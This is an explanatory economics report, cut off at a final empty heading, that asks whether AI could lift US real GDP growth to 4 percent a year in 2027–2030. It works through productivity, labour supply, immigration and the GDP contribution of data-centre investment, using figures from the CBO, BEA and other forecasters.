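# Will AI Raise US Economic Growth to 4 Percent or More in the Later 2020s?

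## What growth of 4 percent would require

Economic growth is usually measured by the increase in real gross domestic product (GDP), which is the value of the goods and services a country produces, minus the value of those used up in making them, adjusted for price changes. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), a federal agency, compiles the US figures. Real GDP has grown by about 3.1 percent a year since 1947, but official forecasters expect slower growth. In *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares budget and economic projections for Congress, projects that growth will average 1.8 percent a year from 2027 to 2036.

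Artificial intelligence (AI) could push growth above that forecast. Software that writes code, drafts documents or answers customers may let people produce more per hour, and companies are spending heavily on the data centres that run it. Four percent is a demanding threshold, about double the official forecast. The US economy has reached it many times, but rarely since 2000.

Potential output is the output an economy can sustain without rising inflation. In a slump, GDP falls below potential because workers and machines stand idle, and in the recovery it can grow very fast for a year or two as they return to work. Once they are busy, sustained GDP growth requires potential output to grow. CBO expects potential output to grow by 2.1 percent a year from 2026 to 2030, and it sees little idle capacity to draw on. It projects unemployment of 4.6 percent in 2026, against a sustainable rate of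 4.2 percent. Closing that gap would raise employment by about 0.4 percent, or 0.1 percentage point a year if spread over four years.

That 2.1 percent already includes some growth from AI. CBO (2026) expects wider use of generative AI to speed up productivity growth, while an ageing population and slow growth in the labour supply hold back economic growth. Reaching 4 percent would therefore require another 1.9 percentage points a year on top of the AI gains CBO has already counted.

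### The test, and two easier ones

Meeting the threshold would require real GDP to grow by an average of at least 4 percent a year from 2027 to 2030, measured from full-year output in 2026 to full-year output in 2030. Four years of 4 percent growth would raise output by 17.0 percent (1.04⁴ = 1.170), compared with 8.2 percent for four years of 2 percent growth, so output in 2030 would be about 8 percent higher at the faster rate. CBO projects federal spending of $7.4 trillion in 2026, or 23.3 percent of GDP, which implies an economy of nearly $32 trillion. Growing at 4 percent instead of 2 percent would therefore add about $2.8 trillion to output in 2030, at 2026 prices.

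Growth could average 4 percent despite a bad year, but if growth in 2027 were 2 percent, the other three years would have to average 4.7 percent. With no growth in 2027, they would have to average 5.4 percent. This matters especially for AI because most people who expect it to have a large effect expect that effect to build over time. A path of 2.5, 3.5, 4.5 and 5.5 percent averages almost exactly 4 percent, so after a gradual start the economy would have to be growing at well over 5 percent by the end of the decade.

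Even if growth reached 4 percent, that alone would not show how much of it AI caused. A surge in immigration could raise growth without AI, and AI could add a full percentage point a year while total growth reached only 3 percent. Measuring AI's effect requires comparing actual output with what output would have been without AI, which nobody can observe, so economists have to model it.

People also use "4 percent growth" to mean much weaker things, the weakest being 4 percent in a single quarter. BEA reports quarterly growth as an annualised rate, which is how much the economy would grow if that quarter's pace continued for a full year, so 4 percent annualised is only about 1 percent over three months. Quarters like that are common. BEA's *Real Gross Domestic Product*, a quarterly table that runs from the spring of 1947 to the third quarter of 2025, shows growth of at least 4 percent in 112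 of 314 quarters, including 19 of the 99 since the start of 2001. Growth in the third quarter of 2026 was 4.3 percent, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), so by this definition growth has already reached 4 percent.

A single quarter of 4 percent growth is weak evidence, because fast quarters occur in slow years. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, charts growth at 4 percent in the second quarter of 2025, but at 0.1 percent in the first quarter and 0.2 percent in the fourth. Output for the whole year rose by 2.1 percent. Quarterly figures can also change considerably after BEA first publishes them. Growth in the third quarter of 2026 was put at 3.4 percent in October and 4.3 percent in November. For the second quarter, BEA (2026) twice gave 1.5 percent before raising the figure to 2.2 percent. A revision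 of that size can move a quarter's growth from below 4 percent to above it, but it changes the level of output by only about 0.2 percent, which hardly matters over four years.

Growth of 4 percent over a calendar year is harder to reach, but it could happen by luck, without a technological revolution. In February 2026, CBO estimated roughly a two-thirds chance that growth in 2026 would fall between 0.5 and 3.9 percent. If the remaining third is split evenly above and below that range, the chance of growth of about 4 percent or more was about one in six.

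Annual growth is measured in two ways, which can give different results. BEA's calendar-year growth compares average output in one year with average output the year before. CBO measures growth from the fourth quarter of one year to the fourth quarter of the next. In 1992 output grew at an annualised 4 percent or more in all four quarters, but calendar-year growth was only 3.5 percent because output had started the year at a low level after the 1990–91 recession. Over four years the two methods usually give similar results. The figures below are for calendar years.

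### How often the US economy has done it

BEA's *Real gross domestic product (chain-type quantity index)* gives the level of output for every year since 1929, and growth rates follow by division. From 1947 to 2025 the average is 3.1 percent a year. James Hamilton, an economist, reaches the same figure from quarterly data in Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026). Growth reached 4 percent in 28 of those 78 years:

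| Years at 4 percent or more | Growth in each year (percent) |
|---|---|
| 1948 | 4.1 |
| 1950–53 | 8.7, 8.0, 4.1, 4.7 |
| 1955 | 7.1 |
| 1959 | 6.9 |
| 1962–66 | 6.1, 4.4, 5.8, 6.5, 6.6 |
| 1968 | 4.9 |
| 1972–73 | 5.3, 5.6 |
| 1976–78 | 5.4, 4.6, 5.5 |
| 1983–85 | 4.6, 7.2, 4.2 |
| 1988 | 4.2 |
| 1994 | 4.0 |
| 1997–2000 | 4.4, 4.5, 4.8, 4.1 |
| 2021 | 6.2 |

The index dates from April 2026. In September, BEA (2026) revised its figures for 2021 onwards, so the most recent rates may have changed slightly. Before the revision, no annual rate from 2022 to 2025 was above 2.9 percent.

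Since 1947, growth has stayed at 4 percent or more for at least four years in a row only three times, in 1950–53, 1962–66 and 1997–2000. But growth can average 4 percent without reaching it every year, and 16 of the 75 spans of four consecutive years did so. The last was 1997–2000, at 4.5 percent. The highest average since then was 3.6 percent in 2021–24, which is inflated because it starts from the pandemic low of 2020. Output fell by 2.1 percent in 2020 and grew by 6.2 percent in 2021, so growth averaged only about 2 percent a year over the two years.

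Rebounds also explain a good part of the older record. The runs that began in 1950, 1976 and 1983 each followed a year of falling output. The late 1990s are the closer parallel for 2027, since output had already grown by 3.8 percent in 1996 and the economy was not recovering from a slump. Computers and the internet played a large part in that episode, which is one reason AI optimists often cite it.

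The long-run average of 3.1 percent is a poor guide to what is normal now. It blends three rather different periods:

| Period | Average growth (percent a year) | Years at 4 percent or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1948–73 | 4.0 | 15 of 26 |
| 1974–2000 | 3.1 | 12 of 27 |
| 2001–25 | 2.1 | 1 of 25 |

US economic growth averaged 4 percent a year for the 25 years after World War II. That is about one percentage point above 3.1 percent, but almost double the average rate of the last 25 years.

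### Where growth comes from

Growth accounting splits output growth into the contributions of labour, capital and efficiency. Start from the idea that output grows when its inputs grow, each input counting in proportion to its share of national income, and that any growth left over comes from using the inputs better. The shares of labour and capital add up to one. A little rearranging then gives:

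GDP growth = growth in hours worked + (labour's share × growth in labour quality) + (capital's share × capital deepening) + TFP growth

Hours worked is the total across the economy. Labour quality rises when the workforce becomes better educated or more experienced, so that an average hour is worth more. Capital deepening is growth in capital per hour worked, where capital means buildings, machines, computers and software. Total factor productivity (TFP) measures efficiency as output per combined unit of labour and capital.

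Growth in hours has a weight of one, although labour earns only part of national income. This is because capital deepening is capital growth minus hours growth. If hours rise by 1 percent and capital per hour stays the same, capital must also rise by 1 percent, and together they raise output by 1 percent.

The other three terms add up to growth in labour productivity, which is output per hour worked, so by definition GDP growth = growth in hours + growth in labour productivity. (CBO's own productivity measure is output per worker, which behaves much the same unless the working week changes.) The longer form of the equation uses income shares as weights, which is right only if businesses pay for labour and capital roughly what each adds to output. That is at best an approximation where some firms have a lot of market power. Statisticians calculate TFP as what is left after subtracting everything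 else, so errors in measuring output, hours or capital end up in it.

AI can affect several of these terms at once. Data centres and their chips are capital, and they count as capital deepening if they grow faster than hours worked. A firm that uses AI to produce more with the same staff and equipment raises TFP. If AI put people out of work for long, hours worked would fall, offsetting some of the gain.

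The weights make 4 percent growth hard to reach through the building boom alone. Suppose, for illustration, that capital's share is one third. Each extra percentage point of GDP growth from capital deepening then requires capital per hour to grow 3 percentage points faster a year. That capital includes the whole national stock of offices, factories, lorries and machinery, as well as servers. By contrast, an extra point of TFP growth adds a full point to GDP growth.

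### The productivity growth that 4 percent implies

The productivity growth needed for 4 percent GDP growth depends first on how fast hours worked grow. Goldman Sachs' *What Is the US Economy's Potential Growth Rate?* (2025) estimates that the labour force will add about 0.3 percentage point a year to growth over the next few years. If hours keep pace with the labour force, economy-wide productivity has to grow by about 3.7 percent a year. Hours growth of 0.4 percent would lower that to 3.6 percent. Goldman Sachs estimates that productivity has grown by about 1.6 percent a year since 2019, up from 1.2 percent before the pandemic. Its forecast through 2029, which includes some help from AI, is 1.7 percent a year, less than half the required rate.

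Private business would need even faster productivity growth. The headline productivity figure covers only the nonfarm business sector, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) defines to exclude farms, general government, households and the nonprofit institutions that serve them. Business as a whole, including farms, made up about 75 percent of GDP in 2012, according to a BLS account of its methods. In much of the other 25 percent, measured productivity barely moves. One reason is that a government department has no sales, so national accountants value its output largely by what it costs to run. A clerk who handles twice as many cases with AI may therefore add nothing to measured output. In the second quarter of 2026, real government output rose at an annualised rate of less than 0.1 percent, against 2.5 percent in private services, according to BEA's *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries,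 Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026). This is consistent with slow growth in measured government productivity, although one quarter of output growth is not enough to establish it.

If productivity outside business did not grow at all, business would have to make up the whole 3.7 percent from three quarters of the economy, which means 3.7 ÷ 0.75, or 4.9 percent a year. That is slightly too harsh. Goldman Sachs puts nonfarm productivity growth at 2.0 percent a year over the last five years and about 1.5 percent before the pandemic, alongside the economy-wide 1.6 and 1.2. Farms are too small to matter here, so with business at 75 percent of GDP those pairs imply growth of 0.3 to 0.4 percent a year in the rest. At that pace outside business, the requirement for business comes to 4.8 percent:

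| | Recent pace (percent a year) | Needed for 4 percent GDP growth (percent a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity, whole economy | 1.6 | 3.7 |
| Productivity, business sector | 2.0 | 4.8 |
| Productivity, rest of the economy | 0.3–0.4 | 0.3–0.4 (assumed) |

The 4.8 percent in the last row could be too high, because nonprofit hospitals and universities can use AI too, and some of their gains will show up in the statistics. In both of Goldman's periods, economy-wide productivity grew about four fifths as fast as nonfarm business productivity. If that ratio held during a boom, business productivity would need to grow 4.6 percent instead of 4.8. The inputs are rounded and the 75 percent share is old, so a difference of a few tenths means little.

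Suppose nonfarm business productivity grew by 3 percent a year, one and a half times its recent pace. That would be a very good result, and many people would take it as proof that AI had transformed the economy. By the same calculation, with the labour force adding 0.3 point, GDP would grow by about 2.7 percent.

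## How many hours Americans will work

If hours worked grew by 0.3 percent a year, as Goldman Sachs forecast in October 2025, productivity would have to grow by 3.7 percent a year for GDP to grow by 4 percent. The labour force has done worse since then, and each tenth of a point less growth in hours adds a tenth of a point to the productivity growth required.

Total hours come from multiplying four numbers:

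hours worked = population aged 16 or over × participation rate × (1 − unemployment rate) × average hours per worker

The participation rate is the share of that population with a job or looking for one. The population leaves out people in the armed forces, prisons and care homes, and in CBO's *The Demographic Outlook* (2026) it comes to 277 million for 2026. In November 2026 participation was 61.8 percent, unemployment was 4.0 percent and the average working week was 34.4 hours, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026), which republishes BLS data. That works out at about 164 million people working 5.7 billion hours a week. (The 34.4 hours covers private payrolls only, so the total is approximate.)

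For small changes, the growth rates of the four parts add up. Hours rise by about 1 percent if participation rises by 0.6 percentage point, if unemployment falls by one point, or if the average week gets 20 minutes longer. Spread over the four years to 2030, any one of these changes would add only a quarter of a point a year to GDP growth.

### Population, ageing and immigration

CBO expects the total population to grow by 0.3 percent a year over the next decade, which would take it from 349 million in 2026 to about 353 million in 2030. It projects that the number of people aged 65 or over will grow fastest, by 1.6 percent a year through 2036, compared with 0.5 percent for those aged 25 to 54, while the number aged 55 to 64 will shrink. People over 65 made up 12.4 percent of the population in 2007 and 17.9 percent in 2024, and will make up 21.2 percent by 2035, according to *U.S.-born labor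 force will shrink over the next decade*, from the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank.

CBO expects labour force participation to fall from 62.5 percent in 2025 to 61.9 percent in 2036 because the population is ageing and older people are less likely to work. If that decline is steady and the population aged 16 or over grows by 0.3 percent a year, the labour force will grow by about 1.4 million people between 2026 and 2030, or 0.2 percent a year. The 2025 reconciliation act, a tax and spending law, contains some incentives to work, but CBO (2026) expects lower immigration to outweigh them.

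Labour force participation was 61.8 percent in November, already slightly below the rate CBO projected for 2036, so the starting point for 2027 is worse than CBO assumed. One month's figure could rebound, however. Goldman Sachs also notes that ageing has so far held back the labour force less than people feared, because more older people have kept working.

CBO's projections also depend on immigration recovering, with net immigration (arrivals minus departures) of 2.9 million from 2028 to 2030, or nearly 1 million a year. Without immigration, the population would start to shrink in 2030, when CBO expects deaths to overtake births. These projections reflect the laws and policies of September 2025, and later estimates of immigration are much lower. *Macroeconomic Implications of Immigration Flows, 2025–2028* (2026), by three economists from two think tanks, the American Enterprise Institute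 (AEI) and the Brookings Institution, estimates that more people left the country than entered it in 2025 and that the same will happen in 2026.

| Net immigration | CBO, January 2025 | CBO, January 2026 | AEI and Brookings, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 2.0 million | 410,000 | −260,000 to −70,000 |
| 2026 | 1.6 million | 570,000 | −890,000 to −340,000 |

Most of the change comes from fewer arrivals, which fell from about 4.7 million in 2024 to 2.6 million in 2025, while departures rose only a little (Gooding 2026, *How Historic US Population Decline, Fueled by Trump, Could Impact Americans*). The midpoint of the newest estimate for 2026 is about 1.2 million people below CBO's figure. That gap is roughly 0.3 percent of the population, enough to cancel a full year of the population growth CBO expected. If immigration stays at the low end of the range, the population could shrink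 by about 700,000 a year in 2027 and 2028 (Brown 2026, *U.S. population could shrink this year for the first time*).

In the low scenario, the AEI and Brookings economists estimate that GDP growth through 2028 would be about 0.2 percentage point a year lower than with historically typical immigration. The Straits Times' *US population poised for historic decline under Trump’s immigration crackdown* (2026) gives the typical level as about 1 million net arrivals a year. A return to that level would therefore recover only about 0.2 point of growth. A much bigger contribution would take net immigration like that of 2022 to 2024, which was 2.9 million, 3.6 million and 2.2 million. The estimate leaves out any effect of immigrants on productivity, which could make the long-run loss larger.

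A fall in immigration would reduce total hours worked by less if US-born people took the vacant jobs. Gooding cites work by the right-leaning Center for Immigration Studies, which argues that enforcement may be improving employment for American-born workers. But Cheremukhin, Wilson and Zhou cite research from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas in *Break-even employment declines as unauthorized immigration outflows continue*, showing that flows of unauthorised immigrant workers raised payroll employment one for one in recent years. If US-born workers were filling the gap on a large scale, participation would probably be rising, but it has been falling.

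The Federal Reserve's *Labor force growth, breakeven employment, and potential GDP growth* (2026) combines population and participation to estimate the potential labour force, which is the size of the labour force when the economy is running normally. This potential labour force grew 1.13 percent in 2024 and 0.75 percent in 2025. The estimate for 2026 is 0.04 percent, with population growth adding 0.15 percentage points and falling participation subtracting 0.11. The previous low since 1960 was 0.39 percent, in 2020. The 2026 estimate dates from April, before the latest immigration figures.

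This makes the late 1990s a less encouraging precedent. By the same Federal Reserve estimates, potential output grew about 4.1 percent a year from 1997 to 2000, with employment contributing 1.3 points and output per worker 2.8 points. If AI raised output per worker as quickly but employment did not grow, potential output would grow only 2.8 percent a year.

### How little slack remains

Lower unemployment can't fill much of the gap. CBO's forecast had room for a small gain, but unemployment was 4.0 percent in November, already below the 4.2 percent that CBO considers sustainable. A return to 4.2 percent by 2030 would reduce growth in hours by about 0.05 percentage point a year.

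Unemployment fell from 4.1 to 4 percent in November because people left the labour force. Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that payrolls shrank by 6,000 and the labour force by about 178,000. Over the year the labour force shrank by 1 million, or about 0.6 percent, though some of that fall may reflect the BLS's January update to its population estimates. Carl Weinberg, chief economist at High Frequency Economics, called the report "awesomely strong", arguing that nearly everyone who wants a job has one. He said that "few idle folks are available to put to work to make more GDP."

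Economists judge monthly job gains against a breakeven rate, the number of new jobs that keeps unemployment steady. Cheremukhin and colleagues estimate that this rate fell from about 250,000 a month in 2023 to roughly zero in late 2025. With labor force participation held constant, it falls from 160,000 to about 30,000 over the same period, so population changes account for about half of the decline and participation changes for the rest. The Federal Reserve estimate for the third quarter of 2026 is 10,000. The St. Louis Fed's *Breakeven Employment Growth* (2026) gives a range of 15,000 to 87,000 for the year, depending on the immigration projection. Immigration has since been closer to the projection used for the low end.

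Payroll gains averaged 63,000 a month in the third quarter, according to Reuters' *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (2026). Even this modest pace, nearly 0.5 percent a year, is faster than the labour force can keep up with. Four years of it would add 3 million jobs. Only 6.9 million people were unemployed in November, so if the labour force stayed flat, the unemployment rate would have to fall to a little over 2 percent.

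The labor market may have more slack than the unemployment rate suggests. Hourly pay rose by 3 percent over the year while prices rose by 3.7 percent, and it would be unusual for real wages to fall if employers were desperate for staff. Jeremy Beck of NumbersUSA, a group that campaigns for lower immigration, told Gooding that nearly 18 million Americans are unemployed, underemployed or want a job. Drawing some of them into work would increase total hours. A one-percentage-point rise in participation by 2030 would add 0.4 percent a year to hours, but ageing is pushing participation down, which makes such a rise harder to achieve.

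### What AI could do to hours

When AI replaces workers, output doesn't automatically rise. If a firm uses AI to produce the same output with 90 people instead of 100, output per hour rises by 11 percent, hours fall by 10 percent, and GDP doesn't change. GDP grows only if the other ten people find work elsewhere or the firm uses its lower costs to expand. How quickly displaced people find new work therefore matters a lot for growth over a period as short as four years.

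Some workers displaced by AI will take a while to find new jobs. Goldman Sachs expects this to raise unemployment temporarily, as it did with earlier technologies. Others may retire early or stop looking for work, which would lower labor force participation. If AI raised the unemployment rate by one percentage point by 2030, growth in hours worked would be about a quarter of a point lower each year. A much larger increase would outweigh everything else in this calculation. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, suggested in 2025 that AI could push unemployment to 10–20 percent within five years. If unemployment rose from 4 to 10 percent by 2030, hours would fall by about 1.6 percent a year, and productivity would have to grow by about 5.7 percent a year for GDP to grow by 4 percent.

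AI could also raise the number of hours Americans work. Automating part of a job can make the remaining parts more valuable, and new products create work that didn't exist before. If these changes raise pay, some people who had stopped working may return to work. But higher pay can reduce hours, because people who earn more can afford to work less. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) point out in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* that theory does not settle which effect is larger in the short run.

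A paper published by the Chicago Fed reports a survey of economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public. The median respondent in each group expects labor force participation to decline slightly by 2030, by about as much as demographic change would explain. So the typical forecast includes little effect of AI on participation this decade.

The experts surveyed also considered a scenario in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. They expect participation would then fall from 62 percent to 55 percent by 2050, and they attribute about half of the decline, or around 10 million lost jobs, to AI. Spread evenly, the whole decline would reduce the labour force by about 0.5 percent a year. The effect before 2030 could be smaller if firms took years to adopt the technology, or larger if the job losses came early.

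### The evidence so far

The clearest sign of lost work is among young people in exposed occupations, those with many tasks that AI could do or greatly speed up. Karger and colleagues review four studies, which have mixed findings. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell by 13 percent in relative terms after generative AI became widely available. Older workers saw little effect. Wages in the exposed jobs rose, which would be consistent with firms keeping experienced staff and hiring fewer beginners.

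Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found a similar decline among young workers in Denmark, but they also had data on which firms had adopted generative AI, and the decline was not linked to adoption. If AI were directly replacing junior staff, we would expect the largest declines at the firms using it. Something else, such as weaker demand, may explain much of the pattern. AI could still contribute, since a firm might stop hiring juniors because it expects to use AI later or is losing business to a rival that already uses it.

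The other two studies are broader. Gimbel and colleagues (2025) found that the share of workers in occupations at each level of AI exposure had stayed largely stable. Davis (2026) found that employment in highly exposed sectors had lagged the rest of the economy since late 2022, but that wages there had not fallen.

Even if AI caused the whole 13 percent decline, the effect on national hours would be small. If young workers in the most exposed occupations were 2 percent of all workers, and none of those affected found another job, total employment would fall by about 0.3 percent. That would be a serious problem for those workers, but spread over several years it would barely show up in GDP growth.

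The national figures don't show large-scale displacement either. Job growth fell from an average of 166,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 17,000 after the middle of 2025, yet unemployment rose only slightly, according to the San Francisco Fed's *Monetary Policy in a Slow (to No) Growth Labor Market*. If AI were destroying jobs quickly, unemployment should have risen much more. Displaced workers who gave up looking would not count as unemployed, so AI may have contributed to the fall in participation. Ageing and lower immigration are enough to explain most of the slowdown in hiring.

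### What this means for productivity

Total hours worked will most likely grow between zero and 0.3 percent a year from 2027 to 2030, and a small decline is quite possible if net immigration stays negative. Growth of 1 percent a year would require another immigration surge or a large rise in labour force participation, of about 1.7 percentage points by 2030 even if the adult population grew as CBO expects. The table shows how fast economy-wide productivity would have to grow in each case for GDP to grow 4 percent a year, and compares that with the 1.6 percent a year that Goldman Sachs estimates since 2019. The second column shows roughly when the labour force last grew at a similar pace, based on the Federal Reserve series.

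| Growth in hours (percent a year) | Last similar growth in the potential labour force | Productivity growth needed (percent a year) | Multiple of recent pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2026 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 2017–21 | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 2022–24 | 3.0 | 1.9 |

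## What spending on AI adds to demand

With hours worked barely growing, lasting 4 percent growth would have to come almost entirely from productivity. But AI can raise GDP before it makes anyone more productive. Companies have to build data centres before they can sell much AI, and what they spend on them counts in GDP as it happens. This spending has been large enough that some commentators credit it with most of recent US growth. Its actual contribution depends mainly on how much of it goes to imports.

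### Why an imported server adds almost nothing

BEA calculates GDP by adding up spending on final goods and services:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

Consumption is household spending. Investment is business spending on buildings, equipment and software, plus house building and any increase in inventories (stocks of unsold goods). A business's running costs, such as electricity or a chatbot subscription for its staff, don't count separately, because they are already in the price of whatever the business sells.

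Consumption, investment and government spending include foreign goods as well as American ones. GDP measures only what the country produces, so BEA subtracts imports. This removes spending already counted in the other terms, so imports don't themselves reduce GDP. When a company in Virginia buys a $3 million rack of servers from a factory in Mexico, investment and imports each rise by $3 million, and GDP doesn't change. Delivering and installing the rack does add to GDP, as does constructing the building around it, because that work isn't imported.

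Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, give figures that can serve for an example. The three economists, who work at the Bank of Italy, put the cost of deploying a modern rack of AI chips at about $4.5 million, including land, buildings, power and cooling. The rack itself is roughly two thirds of that. Suppose a company spends $100 in the same proportions, imports the whole rack, and buys everything else from American builders and suppliers:

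| | Investment | Imports to subtract | GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imported servers | $67 | $67 | $0 |
| Domestic construction and installation | $33 | $0 | $33 |
| Total | $100 | $67 | $33 |

For a real data centre, $33 may be too high, because buying land that already exists adds nothing to GDP and some of the power and cooling equipment comes from abroad. But American firms assemble some servers in the US, and American companies such as Nvidia design most of the chips, so the figure may instead be too low. Design work done in California is US production even if a factory in Taiwan makes the chip. It should appear in the accounts as an export of services, but Carpinelli and colleagues warn that the statistics may miss part of it.

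AI spending's contribution to growth depends on how much the spending changes from one year to the next. If spending on data centres rises from $100 to $150, GDP rises by about $17. If it stays at $150 the following year, it adds nothing to that year's growth. If it then drops back to $100, GDP falls by about $17.

Raising growth through construction alone would be very expensive. One percentage point of growth in a $32 trillion economy is about $320 billion of extra production. If a third of data-centre spending stays in the country, companies would have to spend about $960 billion more each year than the year before to add that point. By 2030 they would be spending $3.8 trillion a year more than in 2026. The large tech companies that Carpinelli and colleagues track made $245 billion of capital expenditure in 2024 and more than $275 billion in the first nine months of 2025. A few American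 chip plants have begun production, which could keep more of the money in the country. But even if two thirds of it stayed, spending would have to rise by $480 billion every year, about twice what those companies spent in 2024.

### The third quarter of 2026

The third quarter of 2026 is weaker evidence for an AI boom than it first appears. GDP grew at an annualised 4.3 percent in BEA's second estimate, and final sales to private domestic purchasers, which combine consumer spending with private investment other than inventories, grew by 5.8 percent. Economists like this second measure because it leaves out trade, inventories and government spending, which can swing a lot from one quarter to the next. But it includes imported goods, so it measures growth in Americans' spending rather than their production. Private sales outpaced GDP by even more in the second quarter, growing by 4.6 percent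 while GDP grew by 2.2 percent.

BEA attributes the third-quarter growth to investment, consumer spending and government spending. Exports fell and imports rose. BEA's first estimate, since revised, put growth at 3.4 percent. In that estimate, investment in information-processing equipment, which includes servers, grew by 37.4 percent and investment in industrial equipment by 24.7 percent, while consumer spending grew by 3.8 percent (Lichtenberg 2026, *A 3.4% GDP print hides a ‘haunted’ housing market*). Inventories added 1.6 percentage points to GDP growth. Trade subtracted 3.3 points, offsetting about half of the 6.7 points added by domestic spending, including inventories.

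The inventory gain is unlikely to last. Stockbuilding adds to growth only if stocks rise by more than they did the quarter before, and firms can't keep that up for long. The gain may also have added little to GDP. According to BEA's *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), the biggest inventory increases were in wholesale trade and manufacturing. Some of those goods were probably imported, and an imported server adds no more to GDP in a warehouse than in use.

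Software was the largest contributor to the revision of real third-quarter GDP growth from 3.4 to 4.3 percent. According to IANS's *US revises third-quarter growth up to 4.3 pc* (2026), BEA raised its estimate of software investment mainly because of revised data on producer prices. If prices rose by less than BEA first thought, the same spending bought more software. GDP growth before adjusting for prices rose only 0.6 point, from 5.6 to 6.2 percent, so about a third of the 0.9-point revision came from lower estimates of inflation.

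EconoTimes' *Trump Calls for Probe After U.S. Q3 GDP Growth Revised to 4.3%* (2026) reports that President Trump called for an investigation, alleging the change was deliberate. We have fairly good reason to trust the new figure. BEA also estimates gross domestic income, which adds up wages, profits and other incomes instead of spending and should in theory equal GDP. Gross domestic income grew by 4.4 percent. BEA will publish a third estimate of GDP on 23 December.

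The quarters before were much weaker:

| Quarter | GDP growth (percent, annualised) |
|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.2 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 2.5 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 2.2 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 4.3 |

Each annualised rate covers a quarter of a year, so growth over the four quarters is (1.002 × 1.025 × 1.022 × 1.043)^(1/4) − 1, or 2.3 percent. The weak fourth quarter, which included a long federal government shutdown, lowers this figure. Over the first three quarters of 2026, growth averaged an annualised 3.0 percent, which is good by recent standards but one percentage point short of 4 percent.

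Something similar happened a year earlier. BEA's *Gross Domestic Product, 3rd Quarter 2025 (Updated Estimate)* (2026) put growth at 4.4 percent in the third quarter of 2025, up from 3.8 percent in the second. In March, BEA (2026) estimated that growth fell to 0.7 percent in the fourth quarter, and it has since cut that estimate to 0.2 percent.

The economy seems to be slowing again, though less sharply. Chinn (2026), in *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”*, cites a late-November estimate that both GDP and private domestic sales will grow 2.9 percent in the fourth quarter. In late October, Goldman Sachs expected GDP growth of 1.8 percent. Consumer spending, adjusted for inflation, did not grow in September or October. GDP will have grown by 3.0 percent from the end of 2025 to the end of 2026 if the 2.9 percent estimate is right, or by 2.7 percent if Goldman Sachs is right.

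### How much of recent growth came from AI

BEA has no separate category for AI, so most researchers use investment in information-processing equipment and software as a proxy. This includes office laptops and payroll programs but leaves out data-centre buildings and the power stations that supply them. Published estimates differ mostly because they treat imports differently.

The largest estimates do not subtract imports. Carpinelli and colleagues collect several from 2025. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, calculated that equipment and software accounted for 92 percent of the growth in US demand in the first half of that year. J.P. Morgan estimated that AI-related capital spending had added 1.1 percentage points to GDP growth, more than consumer spending had. Evercore ISI, an investment research firm, estimated that AI investment would account for 70 percent of growth in the same period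 if imports were ignored.

Subtracting imports greatly reduces technology investment's contribution to GDP growth. In the first quarter of 2025, investment in computers grew at an annualised rate of 104 percent, while imports of computers grew at 236 percent. Carpinelli and colleagues find that technology investment added more than 1 percentage point to GDP growth that quarter before subtracting technology imports, and almost 0.3 point afterwards. In the next two quarters, it added 0.6 and 0.2 point after subtracting imports. They estimate that this net contribution averaged around a fifth of GDP growth over the nine months. Consumer spending contributed more in each quarter, adding 0.4, 1.7 and 2.4 points.

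The first-quarter figure is probably a bit low. Imports grew so much faster than investment that some of the machines must have gone into storage. Those machines would immediately count as imports, but they would count as inventories rather than technology investment, so the calculation would subtract them without having added them.

Another method avoids the problem by measuring what each industry produces. Carpinelli and colleagues add up value added (sales minus the cost of bought-in goods and services) in computer manufacturing, data processing and computer systems design. These industries contributed 0.5 percentage points to growth in the first quarter of 2025 and 0.7 in the second, about 40 percent of growth in that half-year. The total includes sales of cloud and AI services and the building of data centres, but also a lot of ordinary computing. Foreign customers don't yet seem to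 account for much of it. Exports of computer services reached an annual rate of $82 billion in the third quarter of 2025. That was about $8 billion, or 11 percent, more than a year earlier, an increase of less than 0.03 percent of US GDP.

Oxford Economics' *US AI Tracker* (2026) gives a similar estimate for the whole year, with AI spending adding 0.4 point to GDP growth in 2025 "through various channels". Oxford Economics expects about the same in 2026. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, puts the contribution of AI investment to recent growth much higher, at about 1.3 points, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026). His figure is close to the 2025 estimates that don't subtract imports, and hard to reconcile with those that do.

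The net contribution of AI investment to growth may have been close to zero in the third quarter of 2026. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) compares investment in computers and software with imports of computers, parts and semiconductors. The revision raised both, and their effects on GDP growth roughly cancelled out. The comparison omits data-centre construction, and some of the imported chips go into products other than data centres, so the true contribution was probably somewhat positive. Even so, it would be wrong to credit AI investment with most of the 4.3 percent growth.

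These are all accounting exercises. They show where growth appeared, not what would have happened without AI. Construction workers spend their wages, which creates more demand. But if companies had not built data centres, interest rates might have been lower and people might have built more houses. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, tries to account for both effects by running the Federal Reserve's model of the economy with and without the building boom. He finds that the boom has raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent. This is the total effect on the level of GDP since the boom began, so the effect on growth in any one year is smaller. The estimate excludes any productivity gains.

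The result comes from a single model, as Furman says, and another might give a larger effect. But it fits the accounting estimates fairly well. It also shows how little one can infer about GDP from the 92 percent figure for 2025, which Furman also produced.

### Share prices and consumption

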